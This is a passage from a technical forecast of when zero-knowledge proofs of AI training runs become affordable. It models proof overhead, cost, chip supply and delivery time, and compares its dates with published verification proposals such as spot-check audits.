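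The formulas assume that k falls at a constant rate from now until it reaches the floor. They leave out the one-off gain from chips built for proving, which is added separately below.

### What a full proof would cost today

The computation needed for a proof today is C × k. The table also gives the number of H100s needed to finish the proof in one year.

| Overhead today | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
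|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $1.7 billion, 95,000 H100s | $17 billion, 950,000 H100s | $170 billion, 9.5 million H100s |
| 2,000 | $28 billion, 1.6 million H100s | $280 billion, 16 million H100s | $2.8 trillion, 160 million H100s |
| 500,000 | $7 trillion, 400 million H100s | $69 trillion, 4 billion H100s | $690 trillion, 40 billion H100s |

Large developers could already afford the smallest of these proofs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. At that rate, the $1.7 billion for the smallest proof is about 15 days of spending, and the $170 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP is more than four years of it. The obstacle to the smallest proof is that nobody has built a training prover with an overhead of 120.

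The supply of chips rules out more of the table. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. That total had tripled during the year, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million, bringing the total to roughly 53 million. At an overhead of 2,000, a year-long proof of a 10^27 run would need three times that total.

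One fairly ordinary data centre could prove a training run of 10^25 FLOP at an overhead of 120. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 105,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, that site could finish the proof in 11 months.

The comparison depends on how well the prover uses the chips. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one of Google's newest TPUs as 2.3 H100s, but a prover that relies on ordinary integer instructions might not run 2.3 times as fast on the TPU as on an H100.

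### A fixed share of the training cost

After t years, the overhead is k ÷ a^t. Setting this equal to the share s and solving for t gives

t = ln(k ÷ s) ÷ ln(a),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula counts how many times k must be divided by a to reach s. From a start of 120, the overhead must fall by a factor of 1,200 to reach 0.1. Ten halvings give a factor of 1,024, so the wait at a = 2 is slightly more than ten years.

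The cost of the run, h and g all cancel out.

A target of 10% is looser than the one proposed by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who argue that verification makes economic sense at the frontier only if the overhead is a single-digit percentage. Their figure covers only the overhead on the training run itself, and a full accounting also has to include generating the proofs.

Before allowing for a floor, the formula gives these dates for a 10% share:

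| Overhead today | a = 2 | a = 5 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2037 (10.2 years) | 2031 (4.4 years) | 2030 (3.1 years) |
| 2,000 | 2041 (14.3 years) | 2033 (6.2 years) | 2031 (4.3 years) |
| 500,000 | 2049 (22.3 years) | 2036 (9.6 years) | 2033 (6.7 years) |

None of these dates survives the floor. With a floor, the overhead after t years is the larger of k ÷ a^t and f, so the test is never met if

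f > s.

In the middle case, the overhead starts at 2,000 and falls by a factor of 5 a year. It reaches its floor of 10 after 3.3 years, in early 2030. The proof still takes ten times as much compute as the training run, so the forecast changes from the formula's date of 2033 to never. A faster rate of improvement would only bring the overhead to the floor sooner.

Proving chips would not be enough to reach the 10% target. Under the high estimate of their contribution, they lower the floor from 10 times the cost of the run to the cost of the run itself. That would just meet the easier 100% target, which the middle case would otherwise reach in 2031. Reaching 10% would require a different kind of proof, such as one that commits to far fewer intermediate values. For a bit-exact proof of a BF16 run, the floor is 100,000 times the 10% target.

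### A fixed run and a fixed budget

For a run that stays the same size, the price of the proof falls by a factor of a × h each year. It reaches the budget after

t = ln(C × k ÷ B) ÷ ln(a × h).

In the middle case, a × h is 5 × 1.35 = 6.75. A proof of 10^25 FLOP that costs $28 billion now would cost $4.1 billion in December 2027 and $610 million in December 2028. The cost would fall below $1 billion after 1.7 years, in the second half of 2028.

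The floor affects this test differently. Once the overhead reaches f, better methods stop helping, but general gains in computing per dollar continue to lower the price. The proof at the floor fits the budget after

t = ln(C × f ÷ B) ÷ ln(h).

Both conditions must hold, so the date is the later of the two. If the second formula gives a negative number, the floor does not delay the date. A fixed run eventually becomes affordable as long as h stays above 1, though the wait can be very long.

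| Overhead today and rate | 10^25 FLOP for $1 billion | 10^26 FLOP for $1 billion | 10^27 FLOP for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, a = 2 | 2027 | 2029 | 2035 (2032 without the floor) |
| 2,000, a = 2 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 (2034 without the floor) |
| 2,000, a = 5 | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 (2031 without the floor) |
| 2,000, a = 10 | 2028 | 2029 | 2035 (2029 without the floor) |
| 500,000, a = 2 | 2043 (2035 without the floor) | 2051 (2038 without the floor) | 2058 (2040 without the floor) |

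The 2027 date follows almost directly from the starting value. A proof at an overhead of 120 costs only $1.7 billion, so a small improvement is enough. But this case assumes that a training prover as efficient as the best inference provers exists today. If building one takes two years, the date would be roughly two years later.

The rate of improvement, *a*, matters less for smaller runs. Doubling it from 5 to 10 brings the date for a 10^25 run forward by less than six months, because the price has to fall only 28-fold.

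In the last column, all the integer cases give the same date, whatever the rate. At the floor, proving a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $14 billion at today's prices. Cheaper computing alone must lower that cost 14-fold, which takes 8.8 years, and every integer case reaches the floor before then.

A budget of $10 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP gives the same dates as the last column, because the run and the budget are both a hundred times smaller. That budget is closer to what a regulator might spend on a single investigation. With a = 2 and no floor, the waits from the three starting values are about 5, 8 and 14 years. With the floor, the first two waits last until 2035 and the third until 2058.

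The bit-exact dates depend heavily on the floor of 10,000, which is a rough estimate. If the floor were 1,000, the proof of a 10^25 run would become affordable in 2035, the same date as with no floor. Someone who wants a proof of an ordinary BF16 run would therefore wait about 9 to 16 years, compared with less than two for an integer run in the middle case.

Chips built for proving matter most where the floor sets the date. The middle estimate is that they contribute a factor of 3, which would lower the floor from 10 to about 3.3 and move the middle-case date for a 10^27 run from 2035 to 2032. They would bring the 2028 date for a 10^25 run forward by only seven months, and since nobody has manufactured such a chip yet, one is unlikely to be ready in time.

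Rental prices have a small effect on the dates. At the median price Narahari cites, $3.39 an hour, the run and its proof both cost 70% more, but the middle date for 10^25 FLOP is only about three months later.

### The growing frontier

The frontier test applies to whichever run is the largest at the time. The cost of that run changes by a factor of g ÷ h each year, so the price of its proof changes by g ÷ (a × h). It reaches the budget after

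t = ln(C × k ÷ B) ÷ ln(a × h ÷ g).

If a × h is less than or equal to g, the price never falls and there is no date. With g at 3.5, the overhead must fall more than 2.6-fold a year (3.5 ÷ 1.35). If runs keep growing five-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, it must fall more than 3.7-fold a year. With five-fold growth and a = 2, the price of proving the frontier run would rise by 85% a year.

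The table gives the dates assuming a starting value of 2,000, a run of 10^27 FLOP today and a budget of $1 billion, before allowing for a floor.

| Growth of the largest run | a must exceed | a = 2 | a = 5 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2 | 1.5 | 2053 | 2033 | 2031 |
| g = 3.5 | 2.6 | Never | 2039 | 2032 |
| g = 5 | 3.7 | Never | 2053 | 2034 |

The middle case gives 2039, which shows why the floor is necessary. By then the largest run would use 3.7×10^33 FLOP and cost about $140 trillion. Proving it for $1 billion would require an overhead of about seven millionths, so the proof would have to use almost no computation compared with the run.

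With a floor of 10, every date in this table becomes "never". A proof at that floor would cost $14 billion today, and that cost rises each year that g is greater than h. A floor of 1 also makes every date "never", because the run alone costs $1.4 billion. The budget would have to grow with the cost of frontier training to meet the test.

#### Measuring the frontier test in chips

The alternative version of the test allows 2 million H100-equivalents for a year. The maximum overhead that passes is then 25 for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and this maximum shrinks by a factor of 3.5 each year as runs grow. It drops below the floor of 10 in about nine months. In none of the cases does the overhead fall to the maximum before then, so this version also gives "never".

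The outcome changes if the limit grows with the chip supply. Let N be the number of H100s needed today for a year-long proof of the largest run, L the number available today, and c the factor by which the chip stock grows each year. Then

t = ln(N ÷ L) ÷ ln(a × c ÷ g).

The price of computing doesn't appear here, because H100-equivalents measure computing power directly. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock soon grows at about the same rate, so c is 2.5. L is a tenth of the estimated 53 million H100-equivalents, or about 5.3 million.

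The highest overhead that passes the test is then 67 today and falls by about 29% a year, because runs grow faster than the chip stock. The middle case meets the test in 2029, when its overhead is about 27. A starting overhead of 120 with a = 2 meets it in 2028, as does a starting overhead of 2,000 with a = 10. A starting overhead of 2,000 with a = 2 never meets it, because the highest passing overhead drops below the floor first. The bit-exact case never comes close to meeting the test.

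These dates mark the start of a limited period. In 2032 the highest overhead that passes falls to 10. After that, even a prover at the floor would need more than a tenth of the world's chips. The period would last longer if growth in the largest runs slowed to match growth in the chip supply. That slowdown must eventually happen, because no run can use more chips than exist.

A proof that meets this test would still be expensive. In 2029 the largest run would use about 2.8×10^28 FLOP and cost $18 billion. Proving it would occupy around 60 million H100-equivalents for a year and cost about $480 billion. Only governments that regarded the proof as a matter of national security could plausibly consider spending that much.

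### How long the proof takes to deliver

The dates so far mark when someone could afford to start proving. The proof arrives later, after

proving time in hours = GPU-hours of the run × k ÷ number of H100s.

Using more chips can shorten this time almost proportionally. Once a run is over, the developer knows the weights before and after every step, so separate machines can prove different steps at the same time and combine the proofs at the end.

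At an overhead of 120, a developer would need 2.5 million H100s to deliver a full proof of a 10^25 FLOP run within the EU's two-week notification period, or 95,000 to deliver it in a year. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would take 23 days. These figures also apply to the middle case in 2028, when the proof becomes affordable, because the overhead is about 120 then.

A more lenient limit is nine months, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly the longest training run that makes economic sense. A proof that takes longer may arrive after the developer has trained a successor. At an overhead of 120, proving a run of 10^25 FLOP within nine months takes 127,000 H100s, and proving a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 12.7 million.

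To prove every run without a backlog at an overhead of k, a developer needs k H100s proving for each H100 training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At an overhead of 120, about 14,000 of them could train while the rest worked on the proof. Those 14,000 could complete a run of 1.4×10^26 FLOP in nine months, with no chips left for experiments or for serving customers. At the floor of 10, one chip in eleven could train, enough for a run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP in the same time.

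Joining the results could add a lot to these times if the individual proofs are hard to check. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and Pogorelec reports that each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread. A 10^25 FLOP run of a model that uses 17 billion weights per token would process about 98 trillion tokens. If those tokens were split into requests of 1,024, the proofs of the forward pass alone would fill 1.8 exabytes, and one thread would need 64,000 years to check them.

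The prover therefore has to combine the proofs before delivering anything. With FlashProve's current design, proving that every proof passes its check could easily take longer than generating the original proofs, since an H100 needs only about nine seconds to prove 1,024 tokens. Attestable's proofs look more suitable because they take 157 to 648 milliseconds to check for sequences of up to about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An overhead of 120 for a complete training proof is realistic only if the individual proofs are that easy to check, or if each one covers far more tokens.

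## Test the forecast and compare it with published estimates

The forecast puts a $1 billion proof of a 10^25 FLOP run in 2028. A tenfold error in the starting overhead, the size of the run or the budget moves that date by little more than a year. The date depends more on the assumptions that the developer trains in integers and that a training prover with an overhead of about 2,000 already exists. Nobody has built such a prover, and allowing one to three years to build it moves the date to around 2030. The most optimistic published estimate points to 2029, but it covers spot checks rather than full proofs.

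### How far each input moves the date

The starting overhead, the cost of the run and the budget enter the date formula as a single ratio. A tenfold error in any of them therefore shifts the date by the same amount,

ln(10) ÷ ln(rate),

where the rate is the factor by which the price of the proof falls each year. The shift is 3.3 years at a rate of 2 and one year at a rate of 10. In the middle case the price falls 6.75-fold a year, so the shift is 1.2 years.

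If the price falls more slowly than forecast, every wait grows by the same factor. For example, if the overhead falls by a factor of 2 a year instead of 5, the price falls 2.7-fold a year and waits become 1.9 times as long. A wait of 1.7 years grows to 3.3, and a wait of 10 years grows to 19. An error in the rate therefore adds the most years when today's price is far above the budget.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. The starting point is September 2028.

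| Input | Range | Date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of the run | Integers, or a bit-exact proof of BF16 | 2028 to 2043 | 15 years |
| Starting overhead | 120 to 18,000 | Early 2027 to late 2029 | 2.6 years |
| Time until someone builds a training prover | None to three years | Late 2028 to early 2031 | 2.5 years |
| Budget | $10 billion to $100 million | Mid-2027 to late 2029 | 2.4 years |
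| Yearly fall in the overhead (a) | 10 to 2 | Early 2028 to spring 2030 | 2.1 years |
| Size of the run | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 1.2 years |
| Cost of training per FLOP | Reference price to double | Late 2028 to early 2029 | 4 months |
| Computing per dollar (h) | 1.47 to 1.25 | Within late 2028 | 2 months |
| Floor on the overhead | 1 to 100 | No change | None |

The first row changes several inputs at once because a bit-exact proof has a different starting overhead, rate and floor. The upper overhead of 18,000 comes from the less favourable reading of VeriLoRA's fine-tuning result.

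The ranking of the inputs depends on the test. For a run of 10^27 FLOP and the same $1 billion, the two inputs at the bottom of the table matter most. The floor sets the middle date of 2035. A floor of 1 would bring that date forward to 2031, and a floor of 100 would delay it to 2043. Varying h over the same small range gives dates from 2033 to 2038.

### Varying the inputs together

Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because several can be wrong at once. A small probability calculation can combine three inputs: the overhead of the first training prover, the yearly fall in overhead after that, and the time until someone builds the prover. The table gives the number of years until a 10^25 FLOP integer run could be proved on a $1 billion budget. In the calculation, computing keeps getting cheaper while developers build the prover.

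| Overhead of the first training prover | Built in 1 year, a = 2 | Built in 1 year, a = 5 | Built in 1 year, a = 10 | Built in 3 years, a = 2 | Built in 3 years, a = 5 | Built in 3 years, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 18,000 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Suppose the middle values of the overhead and of a each have a probability of one half, the outer values have a quarter each, and the two building times are equally likely. These weights are judgements. If the inputs are independent, the probability of each cell is the product of its three weights. For example, the cell with an overhead of 2,000, an a of 5 and one year of building has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%.

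Adding up the cells gives a median wait of 3.7 years, until 2030. The wait has a 19% chance of being shorter than two and a half years and a 19% chance of being longer than five. The single-point forecast of 2028 is therefore near the early end of the range.

The calculation assumes that somebody builds a training prover. If a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will, they should multiply each probability by two-thirds. The calculation also covers only integer runs. Averaging its 2030 date with the 2043 date for ordinary BF16 runs would give a date that fits neither kind of run.

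### Why some inputs must not vary independently

Money and talent affect both the building time and the later rate of improvement, so treating these inputs as independent makes the forecast look more certain than it is. Suppose a well-funded field builds its first training prover in one year and then improves it by a factor of 5 or 10 annually, while a neglected field takes three years and improves it by a factor of 2 or 5. Each value is as likely overall as it was when the inputs were independent, but the chance of a wait shorter than two and a half years rises from 19% to 25%, and so does the chance of a wait longer than five years.

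AI progress has the opposite effect on the frontier test. Capable AI agents speed up work on provers but also bring in the revenue and investment that pay for larger training runs. One version of the test allows a tenth of the world's chips for a year. With a starting overhead of 2,000 and a chip supply that grows 2.5-fold annually, a forecaster who draws a and g separately may pair an a of 10 with a g of 2, which meets this test in 1.3 years, or an a of 2 with a g of 5, which never meets it.

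Both combinations are unlikely if AI progress drives the two rates. Pairing the slow rates (2 and 2), the middle rates (5 and 3.5) and the fast rates (10 and 5) gives waits of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.1 years, which removes the "never" result and most of the spread.

The value of *a* also depends on the starting overhead, because a low starting overhead leaves fewer easy gains. A simple way to keep the inputs consistent is to choose a scenario first, such as a funded race or a neglected field, and then choose every input to fit it.

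### Early judgements that proofs were impractical

Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made one of the earliest judgements, concluding that cryptographic proofs of training could not efficiently cover long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. The passage, as quoted by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, includes no overhead, rate or date, so it describes the provers of 2023 and doesn't forecast later ones.

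Shavit's judgement was right at the time. Cankaya reports in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that ZKML, which appeared a year after Shavit's paper, needed about an hour, 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory to prove 189 million FLOP of inference. If its server rents for $5 an hour, its k is about 20 billion, compared with 107 for FlashProve. This is partly because ZKML proved roughly one token of a small model, a task on which every prover does badly. Shavit's conclusion still holds for long training runs, but for a different reason. Provers for large models now exist, but nobody has extended one to full training.

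The high starting value of 500,000 comes from Baker and colleagues. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite the Baker estimate of training overhead as about 5×10^5 but don't reproduce its derivation. The figure could reflect slow provers, the extra computation needed to emulate floating-point arithmetic, or both. We can't tell which without the derivation, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

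The starting figure of 500,000 accounts for only a small part of the long wait for bit-exact proofs. An integer run that started there and improved at the middle rate would become practical to prove in 2031, less than three years after the middle case. The floor of 10,000 on bit-exact proofs causes the rest of the delay, to 2043.

Baker and colleagues propose a verification plan that doesn't depend on proof overhead falling, because none of its six layers needs a full proof of training. The layers are security features in AI chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues warn that developers could probably circumvent the chip-based and device-based layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

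#### Buterin's ratio

In an October 2025 post, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin asked developers to report overhead as the ratio of the time a computation takes with cryptography to the time it takes without (quoted in Coinpedia's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes New Way to Measure Ethereum's Crypto Performance*). Many developers instead report operations per second, which depends on the hardware.

The ratio is close to the definition of k, and it would have prevented many of the conversion problems in published results. But it does not specify which machine runs the ordinary computation. DeepProve's ratio is about 1,300 on its own server, but its k is about 270,000. By the same conversion, even a ratio of 10 on that server would mean a k of about 2,000. Claims that the ratio will soon fall below 10 need to be converted to k before they enter a forecast.

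### A proof of concept in 36 months

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away, or mid-2029. They expect it to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. This appears to contradict a forecast in which a full proof always costs more than 10% of the run.

The design relies on spot checks. During training, the developer's GPUs publish fingerprints of six sets of values in each layer at every step. A device on the network, which the auditor owns or can authenticate, separately fingerprints the traffic between machines. The auditor chooses what to check only after these fingerprints are fixed. The developer then reloads the stored weights for the chosen step, reruns it and proves that selected values match the fingerprints.

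#### What the single-digit percentage pays for

The percentage covers the developer's preparations but not the proof itself. For a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, making the training deterministic costs $1.6 million to $8.2 million, and computing the fingerprints costs $0.5 million to $1.5 million. Storing the weights from the latest 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, a minor expense at this scale. The total is about 2% to 10% of the budget.

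Even this part is uncertain. The determinism figures come from a much smaller model, and the estimate of fingerprinting overhead assumes an optimised program that doesn't exist yet. With today's deterministic settings, splitting matrix products across chips could add another 6% to 10% to the time per step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the actual slowdown to be small because chips can communicate and compute at the same time, but they haven't tested this on a complete run.

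#### What the proofs cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price a realistic mix of checks for a run of 100,000 steps as follows:

| What each proof checks | Number of checks | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $12 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $60 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 100 | $360 | $36,000 |
| All 126 layers, forward and backward | 10 | $14,000 | $140,000 |

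The total is $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget, which is low because the auditor checks so little of the run. The ten largest proofs cover 0.01% of the steps. Even if all 10,610 checks fell on different steps, they would cover about 11% of the run, so a single forged step would have at least an 89% chance of going undetected.

The cost also depends on what the auditor wants to check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the price of a demanding audit, with 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen full-step checks, at $7 million to $14 million, or 7% to 14% of the budget. Checking only whether a developer exceeded a compute threshold costs $15,000 to $25,000, because large violations affect so many steps that a few random checks can find them. For example, a developer who secretly trains on twice the declared data must use undeclared batches in half of the steps, so seven random checks would expose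 this with a probability of 1 − ½^7, or about 99%.

#### The same design without sampled steps

Checking the whole run at these prices would cost an estimated $107 trillion, roughly a million times the training budget. The $14,000 proof assumes a microbatch of 2,048 tokens, a small part of the data that a large cluster processes in one step. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 7.6 billion microbatches of that size, and each would need its own proof.

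Even that would not be a full proof, because each proof checks only a sample of the entries in every matrix. The auditor could save money by sampling from the matrices of a whole batch at once, but each entry of a weight gradient would then sum over all the tokens in the batch, so each check would take more work.

For complete coverage, an overhead of a million is close to the 5×10^5 that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put their own overhead about five orders of magnitude below that earlier estimate, but they are comparing the overhead of preparing for spot checks with the overhead of proving a run. Spot checks could therefore be possible in 2029 even if full proofs take much longer.

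#### What the 36 months depend on

The timetable rests on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems, not on a measured trend. Three of them are critical:

- Developers need a deterministic backward pass for attention that is less than 5% slower than the ordinary one. Current versions are 23% to 82% slower, and the penalty grows with the length of the sequence.
- Auditors need a fixed way to match the bytes on the network to the values in the model. The standard communication software arranges those bytes differently under different settings.
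- Someone must prove a backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic for a transformer with at least a million weights, matching the GPU bit for bit. Nobody has done this, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it the riskiest step because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

Two further problems directly affect full proofs. One is to reduce the constraints needed to check a multiplication and addition from about 90 to between 30 and 50. The other is to find an algebraic shortcut for floating-point matrix products, which is expected to cut the largest part of the proving computation by a factor of 10 to 100. A tenfold cut in the floor would move the bit-exact date from 2043 to 2035. The proof of concept could succeed in 2029 without this shortcut, but the date for full proofs would then barely change.

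### Zero-knowledge proofs as a second option

Cankaya's 2026 overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, describes a verification system for rival states. The system should take weeks or months to deploy and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya's tentative first choice is to re-run sampled work inside isolated computer rooms that both sides guard. Zero-knowledge proofs are the tentative plan B, "if and when they mature", but Cankaya doesn't estimate when that will be.

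Plan B also relies on sampling. If an auditor checks 3,000 random items and finds no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all items are false. The required number of checks doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so a slow prover can still be useful.

Cankaya illustrates this with zkLLM, which produces about 108 proofs per GPU each day. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 of those requests. If no proof failed that day, a verifier could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Proving every request at the same speed would take about 158 million GPUs, 790 times the number in the fleet.

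In this example, even 0.028% of requests is almost 5 million a day. A bound on the share of false steps also gives weaker assurance about a trained model than about a day of requests. A forged training update carries forward into every later version of the weights, whereas a false answer affects only the user who receives it.

Cankaya's projection to larger models assumes that a model 100 times larger takes only ten times as long to prove, as in zkLLM's tests on smaller models. Extending this trend to a model with 1.3 trillion weights would lower zkLLM's k from 1,900 to 190 with no change to the prover. Larger models would probably gain less, because much of the proving time for the smallest models goes to work that doesn't depend on model size, which makes proving time seem to grow more slowly with size.

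### Signs of a faulty forecast

Comparing a proof with a slow baseline can make the proof look affordable years too early. noze derived a ratio of 75 from the two timings that Cao and colleagues published for a small network, but that ratio compares the proof with an inefficient run of the network. If 75 were used as k, a full proof of a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $1 billion, and the budget test would be nearly met today.

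A paper's conclusion can also differ from what its evidence supports. The compute needed to prove sampled steps may be reported as the compute needed for "verifying training", or a proof about a finished model may be called a "proof of training". Readers can check for this by dividing the reported proving compute by the training FLOP that the proofs cover. For the spot checks of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, this changes the overhead from 0.33% to about a million times the covered training compute.

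The mistake of multiplying speed-ups together is easier to spot, because it soon gives impossible results. FlashProve's k is one-eighteenth of zkLLM's, TensorZKP is 36 times as fast as earlier GPU code, and the simulated zkPHIRE chip is 1,486 times as fast as a CPU. Together these would give a factor of almost a million, cutting an overhead of 2,000 to an impossible 0.002. The gains can't be multiplied because they overlap and have different baselines.

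Extending a trend past its limit produces the same kind of error. The step from ZKML to zkGPT implies a 50-fold gain each year. At that pace, an overhead of 2,000 would fall to 10% of the training cost by mid-2029. But it would pass the estimated floor of 10 after 16 months, so the forecaster would have to name a new kind of proof that could go lower.

### Measurements that should change the forecast

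How much a new result should change the forecast depends on which input it measures. A faster inference prover is useful evidence, but a measured proving time for a training step would replace an assumption.

| Measurement | What it would settle | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a leading model entirely in integers without losing quality | Whether the integer dates apply to frontier models | Makes dates around 2030 relevant to them; otherwise 2043 is the better guide |
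| Someone times a proof of a complete training step, including the optimiser, for a language model with at least a billion weights | The starting overhead | Moves the date by 1.2 years for each factor of ten above or below 2,000 |
| Two provers run the same training benchmark a year apart | The yearly fall in overhead | A factor of 2 nearly doubles the remaining wait; a factor of 10 shortens it by about a quarter |
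| A developer measures the instructions per witness value in a large training proof | The floor | Moves the 10^27 FLOP date between 2031 and 2043 |
| Someone proves a floating-point backward pass bit for bit | Whether exact proofs of ordinary training work in practice | Supports the bit-exact case, but changes its date only if the proof also lowers the floor |

Anthropic's release of FlashProve in November 2026 is a good test of these rules. If its overhead carried over to training, the middle date would be about a year and a half earlier. FlashProve makes a low overhead more likely for the first training prover, but its overhead shouldn't replace the starting value of 2,000 because FlashProve proves only inference.

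If nobody has timed a complete training step for a large language model by the end of 2029, even the slower of the two estimates for building the prover was too optimistic. The forecast dates should then move later by at least the extra delay in building it, minus a small allowance for cheaper computing.
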